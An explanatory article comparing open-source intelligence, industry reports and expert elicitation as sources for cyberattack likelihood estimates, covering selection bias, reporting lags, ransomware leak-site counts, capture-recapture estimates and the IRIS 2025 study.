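# Sources of likelihood data for cyberattacks: open-source intelligence, industry reports and expert elicitation compared

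## What the three kinds of source measure

The likelihood of a cyberattack is the probability that an attack of a given kind will hit a given organisation, or group of organisations, within a given time. Insurers need it to price policies, companies to decide how much to spend on defence, and governments to choose which industries to regulate. Nobody keeps a complete record of attacks, so it has to be estimated, and most estimates are based on three kinds of evidence. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is publicly available information from sources such as news, company disclosures, court records and criminals' websites. An industry report is a study of incidents or losses by a security firm, research firm, insurer or data vendor. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting numerical judgements from several experts, along with how uncertain each judgement is.

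*Forecast Relative Error Decomposition* (2024), a statistics paper that uses attack counts as an application, treats "cyberattack" as an umbrella term with no agreed definition. The standard formula for risk multiplies the probability of a loss event by the size of the loss. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019), in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, note that this formula reduces everything to a single yes-or-no trial, has no time span, and does not separate one victim's loss from the total that a single event causes.

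### The four parts of an attack question

An attack probability means nothing until someone has fixed four things. The event definition is the rule for what counts as an attack. The population is the set of organisations at risk, which supplies the denominator. The period is the span of time. The severity threshold is the smallest harm that qualifies; strictly it belongs to the event definition, but it moves the numbers so much that it is worth stating separately. "A 10% chance of a cyberattack" has none of the four. "A 10% chance that ransomware halts patient care for a day or more at a given English hospital during 2027" has all of them, and at the end of 2027 anyone could check whether the event had happened. (Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.)

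British incident counts for 2024 depend heavily on these choices. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, used freedom-of-information requests to count the incidents that operators of essential services had reported under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which cover incidents with a significant impact on the continuity of a service. They found 30 cybersecurity reports. In the year to August 2024, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counted 1,957 tip-offs, 430 incidents that it handled, and 89 that it classed as significant or highly significant. Ali and Hicks suggest, based on the gap between 30 and 89, that around two-thirds of serious incidents may escape the regulations. They acknowledge that the NCSC covers organisations outside the regulated sectors and has its own severity scale, so the two counts could differ even if every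 operator reported everything.

Thresholds vary within the NIS scheme too. For health services in England, one test is whether an incident puts more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm. For digital services, the tests include 750,000 lost user-hours and damage above £850,000 to a single user. The total also depends on whether reports or incidents are counted. One breach at the supplier SMS-Teknik accounts for five of the 30 reports, because several Scottish health boards reported it.

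When an incident count is repeated, the period it covers is the detail most easily lost. In mid-2026 two outlets covered what appears to be the same speech by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reported that the agency had managed over 200 incidents affecting infrastructure in 12 months, about 75% of them linked to hostile states. The headline of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives the same number for five months and attributes all of the attacks to states. The first version implies about 12 or 13 state-linked incidents a month, and the second implies 40. Unless the two outlets mean different things by an attack, one of them is wrong, and a reader who copies only the "200" cannot tell which rate applies.

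### What each source records

Open sources record attacks that became public. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025), following earlier work by Sasha Romanosky, describes three steps by which an incident enters a database: the victim detects it, someone reports it, and a compiler records it. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American non-profit whose list of data breaches many researchers use, draws on state attorneys general, government agencies, other non-profit sites and the media. An entry in such a list is therefore evidence of a disclosure as well as a breach, and a firm's absence from the list is weak evidence that it had no breach.

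Industry reports record the incidents that reach their publishers. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the latest edition of the telecommunications company's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, covers more than 31,000 incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, at organisations in 145 countries. Mandiant, the Google subsidiary that investigates intrusions, bases its yearly report on its own consultancy work, so the report covers only organisations that hired it. This sample is good for studying how intruders get in but poor for estimating how often intrusions happen, because firms without an intrusion have little reason to call an investigator.

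Expert elicitation records beliefs. Its great advantage is that experts can give a probability for an attack that has never happened, or for next year, whereas a database covers only the past. Unlike an ordinary expert warning, elicitation follows a structured procedure, which may include a Delphi study, where experts revise their estimates after learning of one another's. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Horne warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". Horne has unusual access to evidence, but the warning has no number or severity threshold, and "the coming months" has no end date. Anyone running an elicitation would have to specify all three before asking experts for an estimate.

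The three kinds of source also overlap, so if an expert panel, a vendor and a database all produce an estimate of 5%, they may be relying on the same evidence. Ali and Hicks note that the 2025 edition of Verizon's report mixed the company's own case files with contributions from other organisations and media reports, without a breakdown. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, likewise combined public information with its own intelligence, in unclear proportions, in a count of about 11,079 incidents. Academic conclusions about trends in breach frequency generally rest on the same three databases, according to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023). In *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity*, Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) merged two public collections into 36,030 records and removed 2,618 near-duplicates, mostly high-profile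 incidents that appeared in both. Their filter caught only descriptions with nearly identical wording, so differently worded accounts of the same breach could have remained. Experts also read the news and industry reports before they give their estimates.

### From a count to a probability

Counts give rates, and a rate is not yet a probability. Suppose a firm suffers on average λ attacks of the defined kind per year. Cut the year into n short slices, each with a chance λ/n of an attack, and assume that what happens in one slice has no bearing on the next. The chance of a year without any attack is then (1 − λ/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λ) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one attack is the remainder:

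P = 1 − exp(−λ)

At λ = 0.05, or one attack every twenty years on average, P is 4.9%, which is close to the rate itself. At λ = 2, P is 86%, and the rate cannot be read as a probability because 200% would be meaningless. For a span of t years the exponent becomes −λt, so a firm with λ = 0.05 has a 39% chance of at least one attack within a decade.

The formula overstates a firm's chance of being attacked when the same firms are attacked repeatedly. Five hundred attacks a year on 10,000 firms give an average rate of 0.05, from which the formula calculates a 4.9% chance that a typical firm is attacked at least once. If every victim suffered two attacks, though, only 250 firms were attacked, and the right figure is 2.5%. Attacks can also cluster across firms. Böhme and colleagues point out that a flaw in widely used software exposes many firms at the same time, which does not change each firm's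 own probability but makes an insurer's worst year far worse. They add that probabilities suit opportunistic attackers, who try many targets and do not care which ones they breach, better than attackers who pick one victim and adapt until they succeed. They recommend worst-case analysis and game theory for the second group.

A more common mistake is to confuse a share of incidents with the probability of an incident. Verizon (2026) reported that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software vulnerability. Turning that share into a firm's probability of such a breach requires the base rate, which is how often breaches happen in a defined population over a defined period. If 2% of firms suffer a breach in a year, a firm's chance of one that starts this way is 0.31 × 0.02, or about 0.6%; if 20% do, it is 6.2%. A dataset made up only of breaches cannot provide the base rate, because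 it leaves out the firms that were not breached.

Shares and counts can also move in opposite directions. The share of breaches that involved exploited vulnerabilities rose from 20% in the previous edition to 31%, but if the total had fallen from 100 breaches to 60, the number involving exploits would have dropped from 20 to about 19. Shares also depend on whose cases are counted. For nearly the same twelve months in which Verizon found 20%, Mandiant found exploits in 34% of the cases where it knew how the attackers got in, and it did not know this for a third of its cases.

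### How cases go missing

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 firms, 500 suffer a breach in a year, 400 of those notice it, and 100 of those 400 disclose it. The true rate is 5%, but a researcher who divides public cases by firms finds 1%. Firms notice 80% of breaches and disclose 25% of those they notice, so only 20% become public. A researcher who knew both percentages could divide 1% by 0.2 to recover the true rate, but firms' reports can't supply the first percentage, because firms can't report breaches they never noticed. A loss this large is plausible, since Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3% of incidents become public.

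If every breach had the same chance of passing the filters, the recorded breach rate would be wrong, but comparisons between firms would still hold. Selection bias, the error that arises when recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones, distorts the comparisons too. Suppose the totals are the same as before, but 1,000 of the 10,000 firms are large and have 100 breaches, 60 of them disclosed, while the 9,000 small firms have 400 breaches, 40 of them disclosed. The true breach rate is 10% for large firms and 4.4% for small ones, so the rate for large firms is a little over twice as high. In the public record the rates are 6% and 0.44%, which makes large firms look more than thirteen times as exposed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes similar filtering of AI system failures, in which dramatic harm to vocal, English-speaking victims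 is most likely to get through.

Some incidents are missing from a dataset only because they have not yet come to light. Reporting lag, the time between an incident and its appearance in a dataset, can run to years. The hotel group Marriott's 2014 breach, for example, became public in 2018. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, estimated from several merged databases that organisations discover only 8–18% of events right away. They correct for the lag by dividing each month's count by the share of incidents that should have surfaced by now. If 40% of incidents come to light within a year, 100 known cases from a year ago imply 250 in total. In their data, the raw counts fell in recent months, but the corrected counts rose.

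The correction for reporting delays is itself uncertain. When tested a year later, the counts corrected at the end of 2017 were too low for the latest months, and those corrected at the end of 2018 were too high for most of the earlier months. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) found that delays differ between industries, so one adjustment will not suit every dataset. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*, larger breaches took longer to appear in the records of eight US states, which suggests that the newest part of a dataset undercounts large breaches in particular.

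Likelihood data can change over time because attackers change or because the rules for recording attacks change. New disclosure laws can sharply raise the number of recorded breaches without any change in the number of breaches. From one reporting year to the next, the number of incidents the NCSC handled went from 430 to 429, while the number it ranked as nationally significant rose from 89 to 204. Attacks may have become more damaging, or staff may have applied the categories differently, and the totals alone don't show which. Real changes in attacks also limit how long a base rate stays useful, so a rate that is accurate for 2025 could be too low for 2027. Horne based his warning on AI's growing ability to find software flaws, but officials had not seen a matching rise in exploitation when he gave it, and the 2026 Verizon report uses data from before the newest models.

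### Why a larger dataset does not cure bias

A larger sample reduces random error, the variation caused by chance in which cases are sampled. In the invented example, the observed rate of 1% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. With a million firms and the same disclosure habits, the margin would shrink to 0.02 points, but the estimate would stay around 1%, no closer to 5%.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, were able to measure this effect, because official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations gave them something close to the truth. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people, which the pollster had recruited by random sampling of postal addresses, had the official figure inside its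 margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. They split the error of a survey average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the number of responses, σ the spread of the answers, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether that answer enters the data. For roughly 255 million American adults and 250,000 responses, the middle term, √((N − n)/n), is about 32. With σ near 0.5, a correlation of 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points. The big survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of ten people.

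The error had also grown from a few points in January, so the survey's trend was wrong as well as its level, contrary to the common defence that a biased source at least shows the direction of change. A small sample does not guarantee accuracy either. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found average errors in India of 37% for a survey of about 25,000 people and 14% for one of about 2,700. Large and regulated organisations are more likely to appear in breach databases, so ρ is surely not zero for them, and there is seldom an official count from which to calculate its size.

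Expert estimates need a different check, called calibration, which compares the stated probabilities with how often the events occur. If an expert gives each of 50 unrelated firms a 20% chance of a breach within a year, about ten should be breached. One firm going a year without a breach is very little evidence for or against a 20% forecast, so checking calibration requires many forecasts with clear outcomes, and rare, severe attacks provide few.

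### Attempts, success and loss

Analysts often make the estimate easier by splitting it up, usually with FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a standard from the industry consortium The Open Group, sets out the scheme in full. It divides risk into the frequency of loss events and the size of the loss. The frequency of loss events is the frequency of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds. A firm that faces 20 serious attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, has a loss frequency of 0.2 a year and, by the formula above, an 18% chance of at least one loss. If the average loss is $500,000, the expected cost is $100,000 a year. That average can mislead, because most losses are small and a few are enormous.

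The Open Group uses "vulnerability" to mean the probability that an attack succeeds, rather than a flaw in software. An attack succeeds when the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defence, both measured in percentiles. A defence at the 80th percentile stops four in five attackers if they come from the whole range of skill, but hardly any if only the most skilled fifth attack.

The split helps in choosing a source for each factor. Public records mostly cover attacks that succeeded, so they hold little about failed attempts, which a firm's own logs can show. Insurance claims are better for estimating the size of losses. Experts can estimate any of the factors, and a panel that disagrees about the total can at least use the split to find out whether its members disagree about attempts or defences.

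However, multiplying the factors gives the wrong average when they are correlated. The Open Group assumes that they are independent, but it also lists the effort required among the things that influence whether an attacker acts, so weak firms should draw more attempts. Suppose half of all firms face 30 attempts a year, each with a 1.5% chance of success, and the other half face 10, each with a 0.5% chance. Multiplying the averages, 20 attempts and 1%, gives 0.2 losses a year. The true average is 0.25, and for the weaker half it is 0.45.

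## Open-source counts of ransomware and state-backed attacks

Ransomware is the easiest kind of cyberattack to count from public material, because the criminals publish many of their victims' names. Most groups copy a victim's files before encrypting them, then threaten to release the copy on a leak site, a website where the group names victims and publishes stolen data. Large groups usually have a core team that supplies the software and the website, and partners called affiliates who break into companies and share the ransom. State-backed attackers rarely publicize their attacks, so counts of them depend on journalists and security firms.

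### How a victim reaches a leak site

In *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025) monitored LockBit's leak site for 532 days. LockBit was the most active ransomware group when they began in June 2023. Every six hours their program opened the site through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and saved each victim's name, deadline and ransom demand. LockBit changed its web addresses several times, and for part of 2024 it blocked programs with a puzzle, which the researchers solved using OpenAI's GPT-4o. By December 2024 they had recorded 1,856 victims.

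LockBit's affiliates may first negotiate with a victim in private. If the talks fail, LockBit names the victim on its leak site beside a countdown and publishes the data when the time runs out. In three cases with published chat logs, the talks began up to ten days before the listing. A victim that pays during the private talks may never appear on the site, and outsiders can't count the talks that ended in payment and left no trace.

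Pa and colleagues first saw 981 victims while the countdown to publication was still running. Of these, 853 were later published and 128 disappeared, including 45 that vanished when police seized LockBit's site in February 2024. The other 83 (8.5% of the 981) may have paid, although LockBit could also have dropped them because their data was worthless. A tracker that visits a site every few weeks would miss many of the victims that disappeared. It would also miss some of the published ones, because the median listing lasted a week among those whose removal the researchers could date. The misses would also be uneven across countries. About 30% of South African victims and 22% of Chinese ones disappeared during the countdown, while no German or Japanese ones did, though some countries in this comparison had as few as five victims.

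Leak-site counts also cover slightly different events from ransomware counts. Secureworks' *Unpicking LockBit*, which describes 22 intrusions the firm investigated, includes an affiliate who stole data and demanded money without encrypting anything. LockBit accepted such cases. A listing is therefore a criminal's claim of extortion. Some ransomware attacks never produce a listing, because an attacker who encrypts files without copying any has nothing to publish.

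### Three totals for 2025

Emsisoft's *The State of Ransomware in the U.S.* compares two public trackers, RansomLook and Ransomware.live, which follow leak sites, criminal forums and Telegram channels. Searchlight Cyber's *Ransomware's Record Year* (2026) gives a third set of counts, from the security firm's own monitoring.

| Tracker | Victims, 2023 | Victims, 2024 | Victims, 2025 | Active groups, 2025 |
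|---|---|---|---|---|
| RansomLook | 5,422 | 6,034 | 8,835 | 141 |
| Ransomware.live | 5,336 | 6,129 | 8,159 | 126 |
| Searchlight Cyber | 5,081 | 5,728 | 7,458 | 124 |

RansomLook counted 1,377 (18%) more victims in 2025 than Searchlight Cyber did. It also found 17 more groups, but these probably explain less than half of the gap, because most groups are small. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* found that 47 groups on the 85 sites it tracked had each published fewer than ten victims in the quarter. Even if 17 such groups each published nine victims every quarter, they would add only about 600 over the year.

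The rest of the gap must come from different counts of the same groups. For Akira, the second-largest group of 2025, RansomLook lists 640 victims, Searchlight Cyber 729 and Ransomware.live 750, even though RansomLook has the highest total overall. Trackers can differ on whether to count a company once if it appears twice, whether a claim on Telegram is enough to list a victim, and whether to drop a claim that looks false. Searchlight Cyber describes its method in a short paragraph, and Emsisoft says only that the other two trackers take different approaches, so nobody can tell how much of the gap each cause explains.

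Similar totals can also hide large differences. In 2024 the two trackers in Emsisoft's comparison, Ransomware.live and RansomLook, differed by only 95 victims in total. But Ransomware.live counted 344 victims for a group called Dispossessor, which was not in RansomLook's top five for that year. The fifth group on RansomLook's list had 234 victims, so the trackers differed by at least 110 on Dispossessor alone, and other differences offset at least part of that gap. All three trackers collect claims from the same criminals' websites, so their agreement is not evidence that the claims are true.

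Growth rates depend even more on the choice of tracker. Victims rose by 46% in 2025 according to RansomLook, 33% according to Ransomware.live and 30% according to Searchlight Cyber. For 2023, Emsisoft reports growth of 19% using RansomLook's data and 87% using Ransomware.live's, although the two trackers' totals for that year are almost equal. These figures imply that RansomLook listed about 4,560 victims for 2022 and Ransomware.live about 2,850. Much of the 87% growth probably reflects gaps in Ransomware.live's data for 2022.

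The number of groups has the same problem. Searchlight Cyber counted 73 new groups in 2025, up from 50 the year before, and suggests that AI has made it easier to start one. It also lists better tracking and the rebranding of old groups under new names as causes. The counts don't show how much of the increase comes from each.

### False and repeated claims

Ransomware groups have reasons to exaggerate their number of victims, since a long list attracts affiliates and frightens other companies into paying. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* counted 1,607 new victims in that quarter, 30% fewer than the 2,289 in the previous quarter. Two of the groups that disappeared around then, FunkSec and Babuk-Bjorka, had a record of fake or low-quality claims, so part of the drop may come from fewer false claims.

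LockBit is the best-documented case. In February 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other police forces took over its servers in Operation Cronos. LockBit reopened within days and had a strong incentive to appear unharmed. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* counted 154 "new" victims from the relaunch to mid-May, against 268 in the same period of 2023, but identified at least 48 of them as companies that LockBit had attacked before the takedown. Excluding those 48, the year-on-year fall is 60% rather than 43%.

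According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LockBit Scrambles After Takedown, Repopulates Leak Site with Old Breaches*, the security firm Trend Micro, which had helped the police, judged almost 80% of the relaunched site's entries illegitimate. It found that 68% were old victims posted again and 10% belonged to other groups. By comparison, Intel 471's 48 duplicates make up 31% of its list, but it gives that number as a minimum. Neither rate should be applied to leak sites in general, because a group trying to recover its reputation is close to the worst case for illegitimate entries.

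Smaller distortions occur in normal times. Secureworks reports that in late 2023 LockBit's leader invited affiliates of two troubled rivals to post their victims on LockBit's site, so one attack could appear under two groups' names. It also found that LockBit often claimed to have published data when there was nothing to download. Sometimes the group had run out of storage, and sometimes it may never have had the data. Researchers can remove most duplicates by matching web domains, as Pa and colleagues did, but they can't easily tell a serious breach from a trivial one that the attacker has exaggerated.

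### What the seized records show

False claims raise the leak-site count and quiet payments lower it, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel. Measuring the net error requires access to the criminals' own records. The FBI had that access for seven months inside the systems of Hive, a ransomware group that it helped to shut down in January 2023. According to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023), the bureau's director, Christopher Wray, estimated that only 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. That estimate does not show how many victims appeared on Hive's leak site.

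LockBit's seized records can be compared with its leak-site listings. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports, using data from the seized servers, that affiliates "built" more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024. The security firm WatchGuard counted around 1,500 victims on LockBit 3.0's leak site over nearly the same period. Dividing the number of listed victims by the number of attacks gives a visible share of about 21%.

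That figure assumes that every build became an attack on a separate victim. A build is a copy of the ransomware prepared for use, and an affiliate can prepare one without launching it, or several for the same target. The agency says that 148 of 194 affiliates built attacks, but it treats only the 119 who negotiated with victims as having definitely deployed any. At least 2,110 victims negotiated to some degree, which helps to set the other limit. If all 1,500 listed victims were among the 2,110, and LockBit had no other victims, the site listed 71% of victims. If none of them were, there were at least 3,610 victims, and the site listed at most 42%.

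Based on the seized records, the visible share is therefore between 21% and 71%, with the lowest value coming from the figure of 7,000 attacks. A larger count of listings would raise that value somewhat. Secureworks found over 2,350 LockBit victims from September 2020 to the end of 2023, and Intel 471 found another 145 in the seven weeks before the takedown. Together, these listings would equal only 36% of the 7,000 builds, even though they include nearly two years before the agency's period.

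### An estimate from overlapping lists

Police rarely seize a group's records, but researchers can also use incomplete lists to estimate how many attacks are missing from them. Ecologists count fish by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was about a fifth of all the fish. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applies this method, called capture-recapture, to attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. It matches entries by company name, size and date across three lists: police reports, the cases of the country's leading incident response firm, and leak-site listings.

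Their counts for companies with more than 50 employees allow a simple estimate of the share of attacks that reach a leak site. Police knew of 123 attacks, and 24 of the victims (20%) also appeared on leak sites. The incident response firm had 32 cases, of which five (16%) appeared on leak sites. Either percentage estimates the share for all attacks if being on one list does not make an attack more or less likely to be on another.

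That condition probably fails, since a devastating attack is more likely both to reach the police and to become public. Meurs and colleagues therefore fitted a model that lets some of the lists depend on one another and on company size. It puts the total at about 356 attacks. The three lists together contain 145 of them (41%), police reports about 35%, and leak sites 40 attacks, or 11%. (The paper's abstract describes the 41% or so as reports to the police, but it covers all three lists.)

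The estimate depends on the model. Adding a direct link between police reports and leak-site listings raised the total to about 588 attacks and lowered the visible share to 7%. The researchers rejected this version because its number for small companies was unrealistically high, and the estimates returned to the earlier level when they excluded those companies. They had little confidence in any figure for small companies, for which the 95% interval for unseen attacks ran from about 1,300 to 7,100.

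So leak sites showed between 7% and 20% of attacks on larger Dutch companies, below the whole range for LockBit. One likely reason is that the data starts in 2019, when, according to Secureworks, attackers began naming victims. Many attackers early in the period would have had no leak site, while LockBit was a large group with a busy one.

Meurs and colleagues use the model to calculate a yearly risk of 1.3% for companies with more than 250 employees and 0.6% for those with 51 to 250. Leak-site listings alone would give much lower figures, about 0.18% and 0.05%. They also exaggerate the difference between the two groups, making the larger companies look about 3.5 times as exposed, compared with about 2.4 times in the model. An analyst could correct Dutch leak-site figures from those years using the ratios between the modelled and listed rates. Applying the 11% to Ransomware.live's worldwide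 total for 2025 would give some 73,000 attacks, but there is no evidence that the Dutch share holds in other countries or still held in 2025.

### Databases built from news and threat reports

State-backed attacks have no equivalent of a leak site, so researchers rely on databases compiled from published accounts. Three of the best known have different inclusion rules. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, run by a group of research institutes, covers operations with a political dimension, such as those in which a state is the attacker or victim, or the target is critical infrastructure. The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database includes publicly known attacks since 2014, whatever the motive, and separates those that disrupt a service from those that steal information. The VERIS Community Database uses a coding scheme from Verizon to record who acted in public incidents, what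 they did, what they affected and what harm followed.

A ransomware attack on a furniture maker would fit the second and third databases but normally not the first. The three databases count different things, so an analyst has to choose the one whose rule matches the question. Counts also depend on what material compilers can find. American healthcare providers must publicly report breaches that affect 500 or more people, so compilers of the VERIS database can find many hospital cases, which partly explains a high count for hospitals.

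News coverage is a poor guide to how serious or common an attack is. *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media* compares two operations that the Russian security company Kaspersky described. The Mask was a spying campaign against government agencies and energy companies, active since at least 2007. Kaspersky called it the most advanced in the world, but it made few headlines. Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted computer systems at the 2018 Winter Olympics, produced more than 2,000 news stories. A database built from news stories would be much more likely to include Olympic Destroyer than The Mask, so such databases probably overrepresent disruptive attacks relative to spying.

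Press coverage may fill some of the gaps in ransomware leak sites. The researcher Max Smeets had supervised access to the seized LockBit data and compared news stories about 100 companies that had paid with stories about 100 that had refused. Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect* reports that the companies that paid were more likely to make the news. Leak sites are most likely to omit these companies, so combining the two sources should help. Smeets calls the analysis initial, and the payments may not have caused the publicity, because a company whose operations have stopped is more likely both to pay and to attract reporters.

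A compiler who searches in English will also miss attacks that only local media cover. The size of this gap is hard to measure, but country rankings change with the source. China is among the five countries that LockBit hit most, according to data seized by the National Crime Agency. It is not in Searchlight Cyber's top five for the second half of 2025, which is based on listings by all groups and consists of the United States, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and France. The periods and groups differ, and Chinese victims may settle more often, so the difference can't be attributed to language alone. Still, a low count for a country is weak evidence of a low risk there.

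Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack, often comes long after the attack. The United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the Olympic Destroyer attack in October 2020, more than two and a half years after it happened. A database that requires a formal government accusation would have listed no attacker until then, while one that accepts press reports or a security firm's opinion could have named Russia much sooner, at a greater risk of error. Counts of state-backed attacks in recent years are incomplete because of both late discovery and late attribution. If a database stores the date of each attribution, analysts can estimate the attribution delay as they would a reporting lag, though this doesn't help with attacks that nobody ever attributes.

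### Which victims security firms leave out

Databases of state-backed attacks draw heavily on public reports by security firms, and those reports are partly advertising. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue that a firm gains most from writing about new techniques, prominent attackers and the kinds of victim that could become customers. Members of civil society, such as journalists, activists and non-profit groups, can seldom afford security firms' services, and attackers can often reach them with simple methods. Maschmeyer and his colleagues therefore expected firms to under-report attacks on civil society.

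To test this, they collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the firms' reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society. It was the main subject in 22 of these, a secondary subject in 30, and mentioned only in passing in the other 30. Just eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets.

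The firms and the independent centres also differed in the regions they covered and the attackers they named. The firms' reports on civil society included only three operations in Africa, all in Egypt, and none in South America. The independent centres, with about a ninth as many reports, documented twelve cases in five African countries and six in four Latin American ones. The firms named a state behind attacks on civil society in 40 cases, and in 35 of them it was China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres named one of these three in six of 17 cases, and the other states they named included Ethiopia, Mexico and several Gulf states. Across all subjects, the firms named a state with reasonable confidence in only about half of their reports.

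These totals do not prove bias by themselves, because nobody knows what share of targeted attacks hits civil society, and it could be 13%. The independent centres are not a neutral standard either, since they choose to study civil society, as the authors acknowledge. Deibert directs one of them, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, and all three of the study's detailed cases come from Citizen Lab reports.

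Those cases are more persuasive because they hold the attacker constant. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in one phishing campaign by the Russian group APT28, analysed by Citizen Lab, and 36% in another, analysed by the commercial firm Secureworks. Of 57 commercial reports on APT28, 15 mentioned civil society and two made it a priority. Shares of reports and shares of targets are different measures, but someone who read only the other 42 reports would not learn that APT28 attacked civil society at all.

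The second case concerned an attacker that spied on Tibetan activists with a budget of about $1,000. No firm reported on that campaign, though one wrote about the attacker later, after its methods had become more sophisticated. In the third case, five commercial reports covered a group that had also attacked Tibetan activists. None mentioned the activists, although one listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among its technical evidence. The authors accept that their data can't establish why the firms left these victims out.

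The effect on a likelihood estimate depends on which organisation is making it. A defence contractor will find many reports about organisations like itself, while a human rights group will find few. The human rights group can't estimate the number of missing attacks the way the Dutch researchers did for ransomware, because it has no overlapping lists of attacks to compare.

### Where open sources are strongest

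Despite these findings, Maschmeyer described public threat reporting to Cybersecurity Dive as a "great and rich source" of information. Speed is one of the main advantages of open sources. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* counted 2,122 new victims on more than 70 leak sites in that quarter, down 12% from a record 2,416 in the quarter before. It also showed a group called The Gentlemen rising from 40 victims to 166 in three months. Such counts are available early enough to update a forecast for the same year, provided the analyst treats a change in them as a change in the number of victims claimed.

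Open sources also describe attackers in detail. Pa and colleagues obtained deadlines, negotiation logs and prices for stolen data, ranging from $14,000 to nearly $40 million, from the LockBit site. Secureworks could follow individual intruders through a network, including which tools they installed and how many hours they took. An analyst can use such detail to estimate how often attempts succeed, or what a particular defence would stop, even when the overall count is unreliable.

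Outsiders can also check much of this work. Intel 471 could recognise LockBit's recycled victims because the earlier claims were on record. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay put their coded reports online. Meurs and colleagues published how many cases appeared on each combination of lists, so readers who doubt their model can calculate a different estimate.

Open sources include attacks that other records miss. Of the 40 larger Dutch companies on leak sites, 15 were in neither the police reports nor the incident response firm's files. Some attacks would not belong in a record of business losses. In 2018 Citizen Lab found spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident and student living in Canada, because it was already studying the company that made the software. The attack exposed his private conversations with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, who was killed in Istanbul the day after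 Citizen Lab published its report.

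## The IRIS 2025 study of public loss records

Unlike leak-site counts, the *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), or IRIS 2025, covers most kinds of cyber incident and gives its results as yearly probabilities. The Cyentia Institute, an American research firm, produced the study with sponsorship from the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The data come mainly from a database of over 150,000 incidents held by Zywave, a vendor formerly called Advisen. The database draws on breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests, so the study is an industry report based on open-source intelligence.

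IRIS 2025 covers more than cyberattacks. The Cyentia Institute counts any event that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an organisation's information, including accidents. In the previous general edition, the *Information Risk Insights Study* (2022), which used data for 2012–2021, accidental disclosures made up 23% of incidents, and physical incidents such as lost or stolen devices another 11%. Accidental disclosures have since become much less common in the database, so the share of incidents that aren't attacks is probably smaller now.

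### From incident records to a yearly probability

Cyentia first groups the records into overlapping 12-month windows, such as January to December 2023, then February 2023 to January 2024, and counts each organisation's incidents in each window. In the 2022 edition, this gave up to 107 observations per organisation, compared with ten from separate calendar years. The gain in information is much smaller than the increase in observations, because neighbouring windows share eleven of their twelve months and a single incident can appear in twelve windows.

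Cyentia then fits a probability distribution to the counts. According to *Cyentia's Cyber Risk Data & Methodology*, the firm now uses the negative binomial distribution, which allows some organisations to suffer incidents far more often than others. It estimates the distribution with random-effects models, which give each industry or size group its own rate but pull the estimates for groups with little data towards the overall average. The fitted distribution gives the chance of at least one incident in a year.

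For a typical organisation, Cyentia puts that chance at 2.5% in 2008, about 6% in the mid-2010s and 9.3% in 2024. The number of incidents on public record rose even faster, from about 450 a quarter to about 3,000. (Cyentia calls this a 650% increase, but the rounded figures give 567%.) Cyentia attributes part of the early growth to new disclosure laws. Because the probability is based on publicly recorded incidents, the study can't show how much of its near-quadrupling came from more attacks and how much from more disclosure.

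### Differences by sector and size

Cyentia charts the latest probability for eight sectors. Manufacturing has the highest, at 11.2%, up from around 2% fifteen years earlier. The public sector follows at 10.9%, then healthcare (9.1%), information (8.4%), retail (7.3%), finance (6.8%), utilities (4.5%) and entertainment (4.1%).

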